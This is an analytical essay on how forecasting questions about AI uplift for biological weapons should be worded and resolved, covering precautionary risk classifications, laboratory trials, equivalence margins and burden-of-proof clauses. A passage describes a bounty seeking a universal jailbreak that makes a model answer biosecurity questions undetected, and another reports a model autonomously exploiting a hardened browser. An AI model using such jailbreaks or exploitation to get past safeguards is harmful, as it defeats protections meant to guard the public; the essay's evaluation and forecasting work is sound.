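A question that depends on a developer's report can resolve Yes without anyone having shown uplift. AI companies sometimes put a model in a dangerous category because they can't rule out the danger, a practice called precautionary classification. The safeguards are the same as if the company had found the danger, so outsiders can easily miss the difference. But a forecaster needs to know whether a Yes will mean that the company found uplift or only that it couldn't rule it out.

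### Between a passed quiz and a proven effect

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include measures to stop the model from helping with CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the decision as precautionary, because the model had done so well on tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific or technical background.

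Written tests reassure a developer only while models fail them. A model that can't answer questions about growing viruses probably can't help anyone grow one. Once it answers them as well as virologists do, the developer can no longer make that argument, but nobody has yet shown that a novice with the model gets further in a laboratory. That question can stay open for a long time because laboratory trials are slow and expensive.

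Anthropic had more evidence than written tests. In controlled trials, it gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and contained substantially fewer critical failures, which was evidence of uplift in planning. For laboratory work, Anthropic had only a 2024 pilot with eight people, which found no uplift but was too small to support a firm conclusion. As a precaution, Anthropic assumed that help with planning might carry over to the laboratory.

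A company can be right to take such a precaution even if it thinks the model is probably harmless. Suppose that failing to guard a dangerous model would cost 20 times as much as guarding a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, guarding it is the better choice whenever

20 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/21, or about 5%

The ratio of 20 is invented. For a risk as severe as a pandemic it could be much higher, and the company should then act on an even smaller probability. A precautionary classification therefore shows that the company took the danger seriously, but not that it thought the danger was more likely than not.

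### How OpenAI words its decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "High" model in biology and chemistry as one that can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to "treat" ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High. It said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition.

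Some readers missed the qualification. The headline of Nolan (2025), *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, stated the danger as a fact, although the summary beneath it said only that the model could potentially help novices. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, more accurately said that OpenAI believed there was a risk of such help.

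A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, used almost the same words about its reasoning version. The wording was still precautionary the following July, when the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concluded that the new models should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that further laboratory studies of uplift might change this conclusion.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives the same conclusion and the same caveat for a stronger model. Four written tests of laboratory knowledge contributed to the decision:

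| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. Astra passes the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that safety training can't hide what a model knows. This is sensible, but it builds caution into the scores before anyone interprets them. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three passed tests are saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models, and may retire them. None of the four tests compares novices who have the model with novices who don't.

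The wording is inconsistent even within the card. The introduction to the dangerous capabilities chapter says Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, while the detailed section uses the precautionary phrase. Someone resolving a question about whether OpenAI found a model to be High could quote either sentence.

The next level up is Critical. In biology, it covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could engineer one from start to finish without human help. Astra fell short of the thresholds on all four tests for this level, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But it also warned that its tests show only the minimum a model can do, and it described the four thresholds as preliminary. If OpenAI had required strict proof that Astra was below Critical, these results would not have been enough. In practice,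 a company says "we cannot rule it out" when test results no longer reassure it enough, and each company decides how much reassurance it needs.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's documents on Astra's hacking ability show a precaution turning into a finding. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

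Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold. Experts had tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. In the browser attack, opening a web file was enough for Astra's code to escape the browser's protections and run commands on the computer.

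A demonstration could settle more here than in biology because the Critical definition is about what the model can do by itself. The tests had no comparison group, so they didn't measure uplift, but they still showed that the attacks worked.

Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether OpenAI would report a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity by 31 August 2026. By then, the company had said only that it couldn't rule out that level. The question would have resolved No if it required a finding that a model had reached Critical, but Yes if "cannot rule it out" was enough.

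### A question that changed its answer

This problem arose with a question in the AI 2025 survey, which AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The question asked whether OpenAI would report an AI system, "as of December 31st 2025", with a score of High or above on CBRN risk before safeguards. The median forecast among the survey's 421 respondents was 30%. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* has the same wording and shows a forecast of 10%.

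At the time, OpenAI was using the first version of its framework, from 2023. A model would score High if it could either enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat or give people with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create a CBRN threat.

OpenAI replaced this framework in April 2025. The new category covered only biological and chemical capabilities. Its High level covered helping novices create known threats, while helping experts develop new threats now belonged to Critical. The survey's organisers announced that the question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI no longer tracked CBRN risk in the same way. They said the same of a question on persuasion, a category OpenAI had dropped. Two other questions, on cybersecurity and on models' ability to act autonomously, had already resolved Yes under the old framework.

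OpenAI then treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High. After the year ended, Epoch AI published a review of the survey, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, that lists the CBRN question as a Yes. The review doesn't explain the change from ambiguous to Yes, and refers readers to the survey for the reasoning behind the resolutions.

Whatever the organisers' reasons, resolving the question as Yes requires two assumptions. The first is that High in the new category is equivalent to High in the old one. The definitions overlap a good deal, but "meaningfully help a novice" may be a lower bar than enabling anyone with basic training to create a threat. The second is that "treated as High" means the same as "reported as having a score of High". There is a fair case for this, since the question was about what OpenAI would report and the company had publicly applied the label. Calling the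 question ambiguous would have ignored a public decision that forecasters had been trying to predict.

One could argue for Yes, No or ambiguous from the same public documents, and the choice had a large effect on how the forecasts scored. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the question resolves Yes and 0.09 if it resolves No, and it gets no score if the question is ruled ambiguous.

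### Did forecasters underestimate uplift, or caution?

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much language models could help people with biology. It says they didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with creating CBRN threats, but that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar".

OpenAI has not gone that far in its own documents. Its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. Seven months after GPT-5.2, it still called the High classification of the GPT-5.6 models a precaution. That would be odd if it had already established that GPT-5.2 met the threshold.

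Evidence supports Epoch AI's interpretation. Epoch AI read the reasons that some forecasters gave, and many had doubted that models would help non-experts much. It also cites a study in which biology experts and forecasters with strong records badly underestimated uplift. Anthropic's planning trials and Zhang's study of computer-based biology tasks also support the interpretation. Someone who expected 2025 models to add little to a search engine was wrong about those tasks.

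The other reading is that forecasters underestimated OpenAI's caution. They may have expected the company to declare High only with strong proof, and perhaps to avoid doing so even then. Epoch AI agrees that respondents overrated OpenAI's incentive to play down its models' risks, but considers this a small part of the explanation, because the same mistake should have affected the forecasts for the other risk categories, and the median respondent was right about cybersecurity and autonomy.

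That comparison is weaker than it looks. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions asked about a rise from Low to Medium, whereas the CBRN question asked about a rise from Medium to High, the level at which OpenAI was expected to add safeguards before release. A company has more reason to avoid a High rating than a Medium one. The only other question about a rise from Medium to High, on persuasion, never resolved.

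The Active Site trial, the best direct measurement, also counts against Epoch AI's reading. Novices with language models did much worse in the laboratory than forecasters had predicted.

A little arithmetic shows why the resolution can't decide between the two readings. Take a forecaster who gave a 30% chance that a 2025 model would provide enough uplift to meet the definition, and who assumed that OpenAI would declare High only if one did. This forecaster's probability of a Yes was 30%. With hindsight, the forecaster might wish to have said 90%, and either of two changes would have produced that number:

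- Raise the chance of uplift from 30% to 90%, and still assume that OpenAI declares High only if the uplift is real.
- Keep the chance of uplift at 30%, but assume that OpenAI would also declare High as a precaution in 86% of cases without it: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.90.

Both versions predict a Yes equally well. But after a Yes, the first forecaster should be certain of uplift, while the second should have raised their probability of uplift only from 30% to 33% (0.3/0.9).

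The forecasters may also have made no mistake. Events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, and this was a single question. The forecasters' stated reasons are better evidence than the resolution, but they may not represent the whole group, since only a few dozen of the 421 respondents explained their forecasts on two other questions in the survey. The evidence suggests that many forecasters were too sceptical about help with written and computer-based work, but it doesn't show that they were too sceptical about help with making a weapon. OpenAI's wording gives good reason to think that the question resolved Yes because the company was cautious.

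### A rating that may have come down

A company can also lower a precautionary classification if it later decides that the danger is smaller than it feared. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes and some got step-by-step* relays a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in summer 2025, because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, and then lowered the rating that autumn. Employees had continued to find problematic answers after the release, including step-by-step guides that they thought a high-school biology student could follow.

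OpenAI's public documents neither confirm nor contradict the downgrade. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology, as it had done for GPT-5 "at launch". That wording doesn't show whether GPT-5's rating changed after launch. The newspaper may also have been describing an internal rating separate from the public one.

The guides don't show uplift by themselves. The Decoder notes that it is an open question whether chatbots add anything to information that is already available.

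A downgrade could have changed the survey's answer, because "as of December 31st 2025" could mean either at any time up to that date or still in force on that date. If OpenAI had treated only GPT-5 as High and had publicly withdrawn that classification in October, the answer would have been Yes on the first reading and No on the second. But OpenAI treated GPT-5.1 as High in November, so the reported downgrade probably doesn't change the answer.

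### Wording that would have prevented the dispute

The most important choice for a question writer is whether "treated as" counts as "found to be". The announcements from 2025 and 2026 would resolve differently under the two wordings:

| Announcement | "Treats the model as" | "Concludes that the model meets the threshold" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3, May 2025 | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, High in biology, summer 2025 | Yes | No |
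| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | Unclear | No |
| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, 1 September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Astra, High in biology, 3 September 2026 | Yes | Unclear |

The 7 August case is unclear because OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical but had not yet assigned it that level. The last case is unclear because the two phrases in the Astra card differ. A writer can resolve that by stating that the more specific passage takes priority when a company's statements differ.

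The criteria should also name the version of the framework and quote the definition, since a company can rewrite its policy at any time. They need a rule for when that happens, such as annulling the question or naming a person to decide whether the new level is at least as demanding as the old one. Annulment is simpler, but it would have thrown out the survey's CBRN question only a few months after forecasters answered it.

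For downgrades, "at any time before the deadline" is usually better than "as of the deadline", because the question can resolve as soon as the company makes its announcement. "As of the deadline" suits a reader who wants to know which safeguards will be in force on a particular day.

With these choices made, a question about findings might read:

*Will OpenAI state, at any time in 2027, that it has concluded that one of its models meets the High threshold for biological and chemical capability, as defined in the Preparedness Framework in force on 1 January 2027? A statement that OpenAI is treating a model as High as a precaution, or cannot rule out that it meets the threshold, does not count. A later downgrade does not change a Yes. If OpenAI changes the definition before making such a statement, the question is annulled.*

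Some question writers may want doubt to count as Yes. Their titles should say "treat as High" so that nobody mistakes a Yes for a finding. A platform can also ask two questions side by side, one on whether OpenAI will treat a new model as High and one on whether it will conclude that the model met the threshold. If forecasters gave the first an 85% chance and the second a 20% chance, readers could see that forecasters expected a precaution much more than a finding.

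## How can a fixed test produce an answer either way?

The answer to a forecasting question about what a company will announce depends partly on how cautious the company is. A question about the result of a fixed-protocol test avoids this problem. Before the test starts, researchers set the model, participants, tasks, effort and analysis, and state what each possible result will mean. The question can then resolve when the results appear, and a No can come as early as a Yes.

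### What the protocol has to settle

If the protocol leaves anything open, critics can use it to dismiss a null result, or researchers can produce a positive one by choosing what to count.

If the protocol names a product but not a version, a critic can say that the researchers used a weak version, and a researcher who wants a positive result can keep switching versions until they get one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the exact version the same throughout. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues instead fixed a list of three companies and gave participants each new model as it came out. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. This kept the trial current, but the result reflects a changing mixture of models and can't show what eight weeks with GPT-5 would have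 done.

The protocol should also state which safeguards are on, so that nobody can blame a null result on refusals or misreport a positive one as a finding about the public product.

Gupta and colleagues tested how well non-experts could plan CBRN attacks, and set a minimum and maximum level of knowledge for participants. In biology, everyone had to have passed a college-level course in a field such as microbiology, and anyone with a biology degree was excluded. Without the minimum, a null result might mean only that participants couldn't follow the model's answers. The maximum prevents researchers from recruiting near-experts, finding a gain and presenting it as help for novices. Gupta and colleagues also fixed the stages of an attack that each plan had to cover, and the experts who graded the plans didn't know who had used the model. The study confirmed material uplift for radiological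 weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

METR's research on software developers shows why tasks should be chosen in advance. The developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. In a second round, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped a lot on these tasks, so the study probably underestimated the benefit. Other developers refused to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. METR concluded that the data did not reliably show how much AI was helping.

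METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design. METR gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, so nobody had that reason to refuse to take part. But because the pilot only compared two models, it doesn't show how much either adds to what people could do alone. Anyone who repeats the Active Site trial in 2030 may face the same choice between a no-AI group and a comparison of models, because by then few novices may be willing to spend eight weeks without AI.

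Limits on time and tools matter for both groups. Without a time limit, a critic can always say that participants would have succeeded with another month. And if the comparison group secretly uses AI, the gap between the groups shrinks. Despite the firewalls in the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group reported occasional use of AI tools, though leaving them out didn't change any conclusions.

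Choosing one main outcome in advance stops either side from picking whichever measure suits it. It also helps if the outcome depends on a physical measurement. When Rodriguez and colleagues rechecked the laboratory notebooks, they changed the count of people who had chosen the right materials, but the count of successes did not change because it depended on DNA sequencing rather than on reading the notebooks.

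Protocols sometimes have to change. After the trial, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure because of practical limits in the experiment. They didn't yet know which samples came from which group, so they couldn't have aimed the change at a particular result. A forecasting question can reasonably allow changes made before researchers know this and exclude later ones.

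The analysis plan should specify the number of participants, the statistical test and how to handle people who drop out. For new claims about AI, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. If twenty teams tested a useless model, the stricter threshold would cut the chance of at least one false positive from 64% to about 10%. But researchers would need a larger trial to detect a real effect.

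Researchers also need to promise to publish whatever they find. Otherwise a developer could withhold an embarrassing result, and a team hoping for a discovery could lose interest in a null one. In biosecurity, a strongly positive result may be dangerous to describe. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts authorised publication of the Active Site results. If such a board blocked a positive result, a question that defaults to No would resolve incorrectly. Researchers can reduce this risk by promising to release the two success rates even if they withhold the details.

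### Asking for a number

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) based a set of forecasting questions on the Active Site trial. Before the results were out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), what percentage of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | People | Internet only | With models | Ratio of the two |
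|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other groups | Between the other groups | – |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

All three groups overestimated success, both with and without models. The virologists overestimated it the most, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were so small that the differences between them were not statistically significant, although the same order appeared in more than three quarters of Parry and colleagues' random resamplings.

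The virologists' forecasts look more accurate than the superforecasters' if the question is how much models would *multiply* success. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, which is closer to the actual 0.79 than the superforecasters' 2.0. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals expected, but the reversal shows that a question writer has to decide which measure matters.

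If Parry and colleagues had asked only whether the trial would find a significant benefit, the answer would have been No, and a forecaster who expected 16% success with models might have received the same score as one who expected 40%. Asking for percentages let them distinguish these forecasts. It also showed that forecasters had overestimated both novices' success without AI and how much models would help.

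A standard penalty for a median forecast is half its distance from the result. With a result of 5.2%, the penalty is (16 − 5.2)/2 = 5.4 points for a forecast of 16% and 17.4 points for a forecast of 40%. For other percentiles, the penalty is lopsided. If someone gives a number that they think the result has a 90% chance of falling below, each point by which the result exceeds it adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each point by which the result falls short adds only 0.1. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting the percentiles they believe. Parry and colleagues scored percentile forecasts on 12 questions, and the 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts.

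Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, which was sensible because the trial had low power.

Forecasts for repeats of the 2025 trial with newer models also varied widely. The median forecasts for the group with models were 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but a quarter of respondents forecast 15% or more for 2030, more than double the internet-only rate in the 2025 trial.

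### How small must the uplift be?

Even when a trial gives a numerical result, someone has to decide whether that result excludes uplift. A trial can't show that the effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is smaller than the exclusion margin, which is the smallest uplift that matters.

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the model makes no difference and checks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to contradict that. If *M* is the margin, expressed as a ratio of success rates, the rule is

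Uplift of *M* or more is excluded if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below *M*.

If the true ratio is *M* or higher, the chance of wrongly excluding it is at most about 2.5%, because a 95% interval falls entirely below the true value only about 2.5% of the time.

The Active Site trial's upper limit of 2.62 excludes uplift if the margin is three, but not if it is two. Researchers must choose the margin before seeing the data, or a developer could choose three afterwards and a critic two. They must also choose the scale beforehand, since the trial's upper limit of 6.9 percentage points would exclude uplift if the margin were ten points, but not if it were five.

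A full equivalence test also has a lower limit, because it checks that two things are nearly the same. For a margin of three, the lower end of the interval would have to be above one third. The trial's was 0.24, so the trial would fail the full test because it didn't rule out that models made novices much worse. A question about uplift needs only the upper limit.

With a margin of two, a trial could produce any of these results:

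| 95% interval for the ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.7 | A doubling is excluded |
| 1.2 to 1.8 | Models help, but a doubling is excluded |
| 0.24 to 2.62 | The trial can't tell |
| 2.3 to 6.0 | Models at least double success |

On the second row, "Is uplift significant?" and "Is a doubling excluded?" would both resolve Yes, even though the two answers seem to mean opposite things. The question writer has to specify which one is meant.

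Larger trials are less likely to end in the third row. Suppose a model really makes no difference, a share *p* of people succeed either way, and each group has *n* people. To have a 90% chance of excluding a ratio of *M*, a trial needs roughly

*n* = [2(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (3.24 / ln *M*)²

If 6.6% of people succeeded without models, as in the Active Site study, excluding a tripling would take about 250 people per group, and excluding a doubling would take about 620, eight times as many as in 2025. If 20% succeeded without models, about 175 per group would be enough to exclude a doubling. Easier tasks or more time could therefore mean recruiting far fewer people, provided the tasks still resembled the dangerous work.

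### A precedent from diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used exclusion margins for a similar problem. It was concerned that new drugs for type 2 diabetes might harm the heart, and no trial could prove that a drug never would. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) instead recommended that companies rule out an increase in risk above a stated size. Companies would calculate the ratio of the risk of heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease in people taking the drug to the same risk in a control group.

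Before approval, the upper end of the 95% interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, a further trial was generally unnecessary. The FDA could therefore approve a drug while some uncertainty remained and require stronger evidence later.

The agency added that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8. A 50% increase in heart risk is bad news for a drug, even if the result passes the margin. Such a result resembles the second row of the table above, where the effect is real but smaller than the margin.

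The guidance also addressed the shortage of events that weakened the Active Site trial. Companies were to include higher-risk patients, such as older people and those with kidney problems, and the guidance suggested that trials would probably need to last at least two years instead of the usual three to six months. An independent committee that didn't know who had taken the drug was to judge each suspected heart problem.

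RAPS, a professional body for specialists in regulation, reports that none of the resulting heart trials found an increased risk of problems caused by blocked blood flow. Some found a reduced risk, and the FDA approved two of the drugs for preventing deaths from heart disease. In March 2020, the FDA published draft guidance to replace the 2008 version (FDA 2020). Regulators can use results from a test with a numerical limit to reconsider a precaution, so precautions don't have to accumulate the way Herley says they do in computer security.

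The comparison with AI has limits. A drug approved in 2010 is the same substance in 2020, and patients don't search for ways to make it more harmful. In 2018, FDA staff asked an advisory committee how far a finding about one drug applied to others of its kind. That question is harder to answer for AI, because the next model is usually more capable than the one in the trial.

### A search with an end date

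A bounty can also have a fixed protocol. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI chose the entrants, and testing began on 16 September 2025.

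The model, the challenge and the meaning of success were fixed, but the announcement gave no end date for testing, so there would have been no clear point at which the search had failed. For a later bounty on GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) announced that testing would end on 27 July 2026 and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A forecasting question could use "nobody found one by 27 July" as a definite outcome.

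Outsiders might never learn the outcome, though, because participants in both programmes had to sign non-disclosure agreements. A question about a bounty therefore needs the company to promise to announce whether it paid the main prize. Publishing how many people took part and for how long would also help, since no claims after 10,000 hours of work is much better evidence than no claims after ten.

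Even a well-documented failure would show only that these people didn't find a jailbreak for this reward in the time available. Someone with a method worth more than $50,000 could keep it secret. A successful jailbreak would show that the safeguards can fail, but wouldn't show that the answers help anyone carry out an attack.

### A score that anyone can check

Benchmarks are cheaper than trials and can give an answer within days. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports when 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters predicted that models would reach various abilities, including outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory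 problems, developed with 57 virologists.

Most participants didn't expect AI to outperform the top team until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it matched the top team as of April 2025. The test and the human score were both fixed, so the error was clear without anyone having to decide what "expert-level" meant. However, the forecasts were about outperforming the team, and FRI reported that o3 *matched* it. A strict question would specify whether a tie counts.

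That summer, o3 was one of the models in the Active Site trial, where novices with models did no better at completing the core tasks than the internet-only group. The benchmark had settled a question about written answers, but it hadn't shown whether models help novices with laboratory work.

### Linking the test to the danger

The result of a fixed protocol applies only to that protocol, a drawback all these designs share. METR points out that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one kind of threat, a novice working in a laboratory, and did not cover, for example, help for expert teams.

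*Principles and Guidelines* has a sentence template for keeping a claim within these limits. Applied to the trial, it would read: among novices attempting three core laboratory tasks over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 models multiplied the completion rate by 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) compared with the internet alone, and any wider claim needs more evidence.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for describing people's behaviour over giving a single answer, on the grounds that regulators are not currently making simple go or no-go decisions based on these studies. A fixed trial can also provide that description. Active Site kept its participants' conversations with the models, so Rodriguez and colleagues could later investigate why the models hadn't helped more.

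Forecasting platforms can partly bridge the gap between the test and the danger by linking three questions:

- Will researchers run the trial and publish its results by the deadline?
- If they do, what will it find? The platform annuls this question if no trial appears.
- If the trial finds a particular result, how likely is a large outbreak?

The second question separates forecasters' beliefs about uplift from their doubts about funding, so readers can see what forecasters expect a trial to find without working it out from other forecasts.

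The second forecast still covers only trials that happen. If funders pay for a trial only when a new model looks dangerous, those trials will show uplift more often than trials run on a fixed timetable would. Running trials about twice a year, as METR suggests, would reduce this bias. It would also give forecasters more reason to work on the second question, since it would be less likely to be annulled.

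On the third question, respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey thought that a fivefold uplift would go with about twice the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 0.7% instead of 0.3%. Their median estimate was 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. The estimated risk may rise more slowly than success in the laboratory partly because the definition of an outbreak included accidents, which novices with chatbots would do little to increase.

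These estimates can also help set the exclusion margin. A government that would not accept a doubling of outbreak risk should set the margin well below five, because the risk could still nearly double even if a trial excluded a fivefold uplift.

Other estimates give a much larger increase in risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case in which AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by one person acting alone then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This ability is more dangerous than completing Active Site's harmless tasks, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but they show that the estimated risk depends heavily on which ability the test is supposed to represent.

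People may also not change their minds as they predicted. In FRI's earlier study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top virology team. A model had done so by April 2025, yet the median in the later survey was still 0.3% before the trial's results came out. The two groups and definitions were not identical, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Even so, this is a reason to treat answers to the third question with caution, especially since a year without such an epidemic would barely help distinguish a forecast of 0.3% from one of 0.7%.

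The risk also depends on the response to a finding. The experts in the earlier study put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. A question about risk should therefore specify which safeguards to assume.

A set of linked questions based on the running example might read:

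*These questions concern the first randomised trial published between 1 January and 31 December 2027 that repeats the three core Active Site tasks over eight weeks. It must compare novices who have a named model, with its safety classifiers off, with novices who have only the internet. The researchers must have registered the main outcome and analysis before the trial began, and promised to publish both success rates whatever they are.*

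*(a) Will such a trial appear?*

*(b) What percentage of each group will complete all three tasks?*

*(c) Will the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates be below 2? A No means only that the trial did not exclude a doubling.*

*(d) If the rate with the model is at least five times the rate without it, what is the chance of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people in 2028, assuming that the safeguards in force on the day of publication stay in place?*

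*If no such trial appears, (b), (c) and (d) are annulled. Question (d) is also annulled if the result is below fivefold or the safeguards change.*

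## Which answer should a question take when the evidence is inconclusive?

Even a well-run trial can end without showing or excluding a doubling, and there may be no trial by the deadline. The resolution criteria therefore need a burden-of-proof clause, a rule for which side must produce evidence and how the question resolves if neither does.

### Four versions of the clause

Suppose a question asks whether access to a named language model at least doubles novices' success at the three core laboratory tasks, compared with the internet alone. As before, a trial *shows* a doubling if it finds one that luck is unlikely to explain, and *excludes* a doubling if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below two. The writer can then choose among four clauses:

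- Default No: *Resolves Yes if a trial published by 31 December 2027 shows a doubling. Otherwise resolves No.*
- Default Yes: *Resolves No if a trial published by 31 December 2027 excludes a doubling. Otherwise resolves Yes.*
- Default annulment: *Resolves Yes if a trial published by 31 December 2027 shows a doubling, and No if one excludes it. Otherwise the platform annuls the question.*
- Three outcomes: *Resolves "Shown" if a trial published by 31 December 2027 shows a doubling, "Excluded" if one excludes it, and "Undetermined" otherwise.*

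Trials can disagree, so each clause also needs a tie-break, such as counting only the first trial that shows or excludes a doubling.

Most forecasting questions about uplift default to No, but the precautionary classifications that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records for OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to a default of Yes.

### One set of beliefs, four forecasts

The forecaster from the earlier example saw a 14% chance that a trial would show a doubling by the deadline. Suppose the same forecaster sees a 10% chance that a trial will exclude one. That leaves a 76% chance that the answer is undetermined, made up of a 68% chance that no adequate trial appears and an 8% chance that one appears but neither shows nor excludes a doubling.

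| Clause | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Default No | 14 | 14% Yes |
| Default Yes | 14 + 76 | 90% Yes |
| Default annulment | 14 / (14 + 10) | 58% Yes |
| Three outcomes | None needed | 14% shown, 10% excluded, 76% undetermined |

All four forecasts come from one person with one set of beliefs, including a 60% belief that the model really does double novices' success.

The 14% is the chance of a positive report. A newspaper could misquote it as "Only a 14% chance that AI helps novices".

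The 90% is the chance that nobody will have excluded a doubling. A regulator who plans to keep a restriction until someone does would want to know this. Only 14 of those 90 percentage points cover outcomes in which a trial shows a doubling, but the figure is likely to be misquoted as "Forecasters 90% sure that AI helps novices".

With default annulment, the 58% forecast is conditional on a conclusive trial, which has only a 24% chance of occurring. A headline such as "AI will probably double novices' success, forecasters say" would leave out that condition. The forecast also depends on how hard it is to exclude a doubling, which takes a larger trial than detecting one. If the chance of exclusion fell from 10% to 5% because trials were too small, the forecast would rise from 58% to 74%, even though the forecaster's belief in uplift hadn't changed.

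The forecast also depends on how the annulment rule is worded. If the platform annuls the question only when no adequate trial appears, and an inconclusive trial counts as No, the forecast is 44%, as in the earlier example of a companion question.

A question with three outcomes is the hardest to misquote, though someone could still report that forecasters think uplift is "more likely to be proved than disproved" and leave out the 76% chance that the evidence is inconclusive. A platform that offers only yes-or-no questions can get the same information by asking two versions side by side, one that defaults to No and one that defaults to Yes. The 14% forecast on the first version is the chance that a trial shows a doubling. The 90% forecast on the second implies a 10% chance that a trial excludes a doubling, which leaves 76% for inconclusive evidence.

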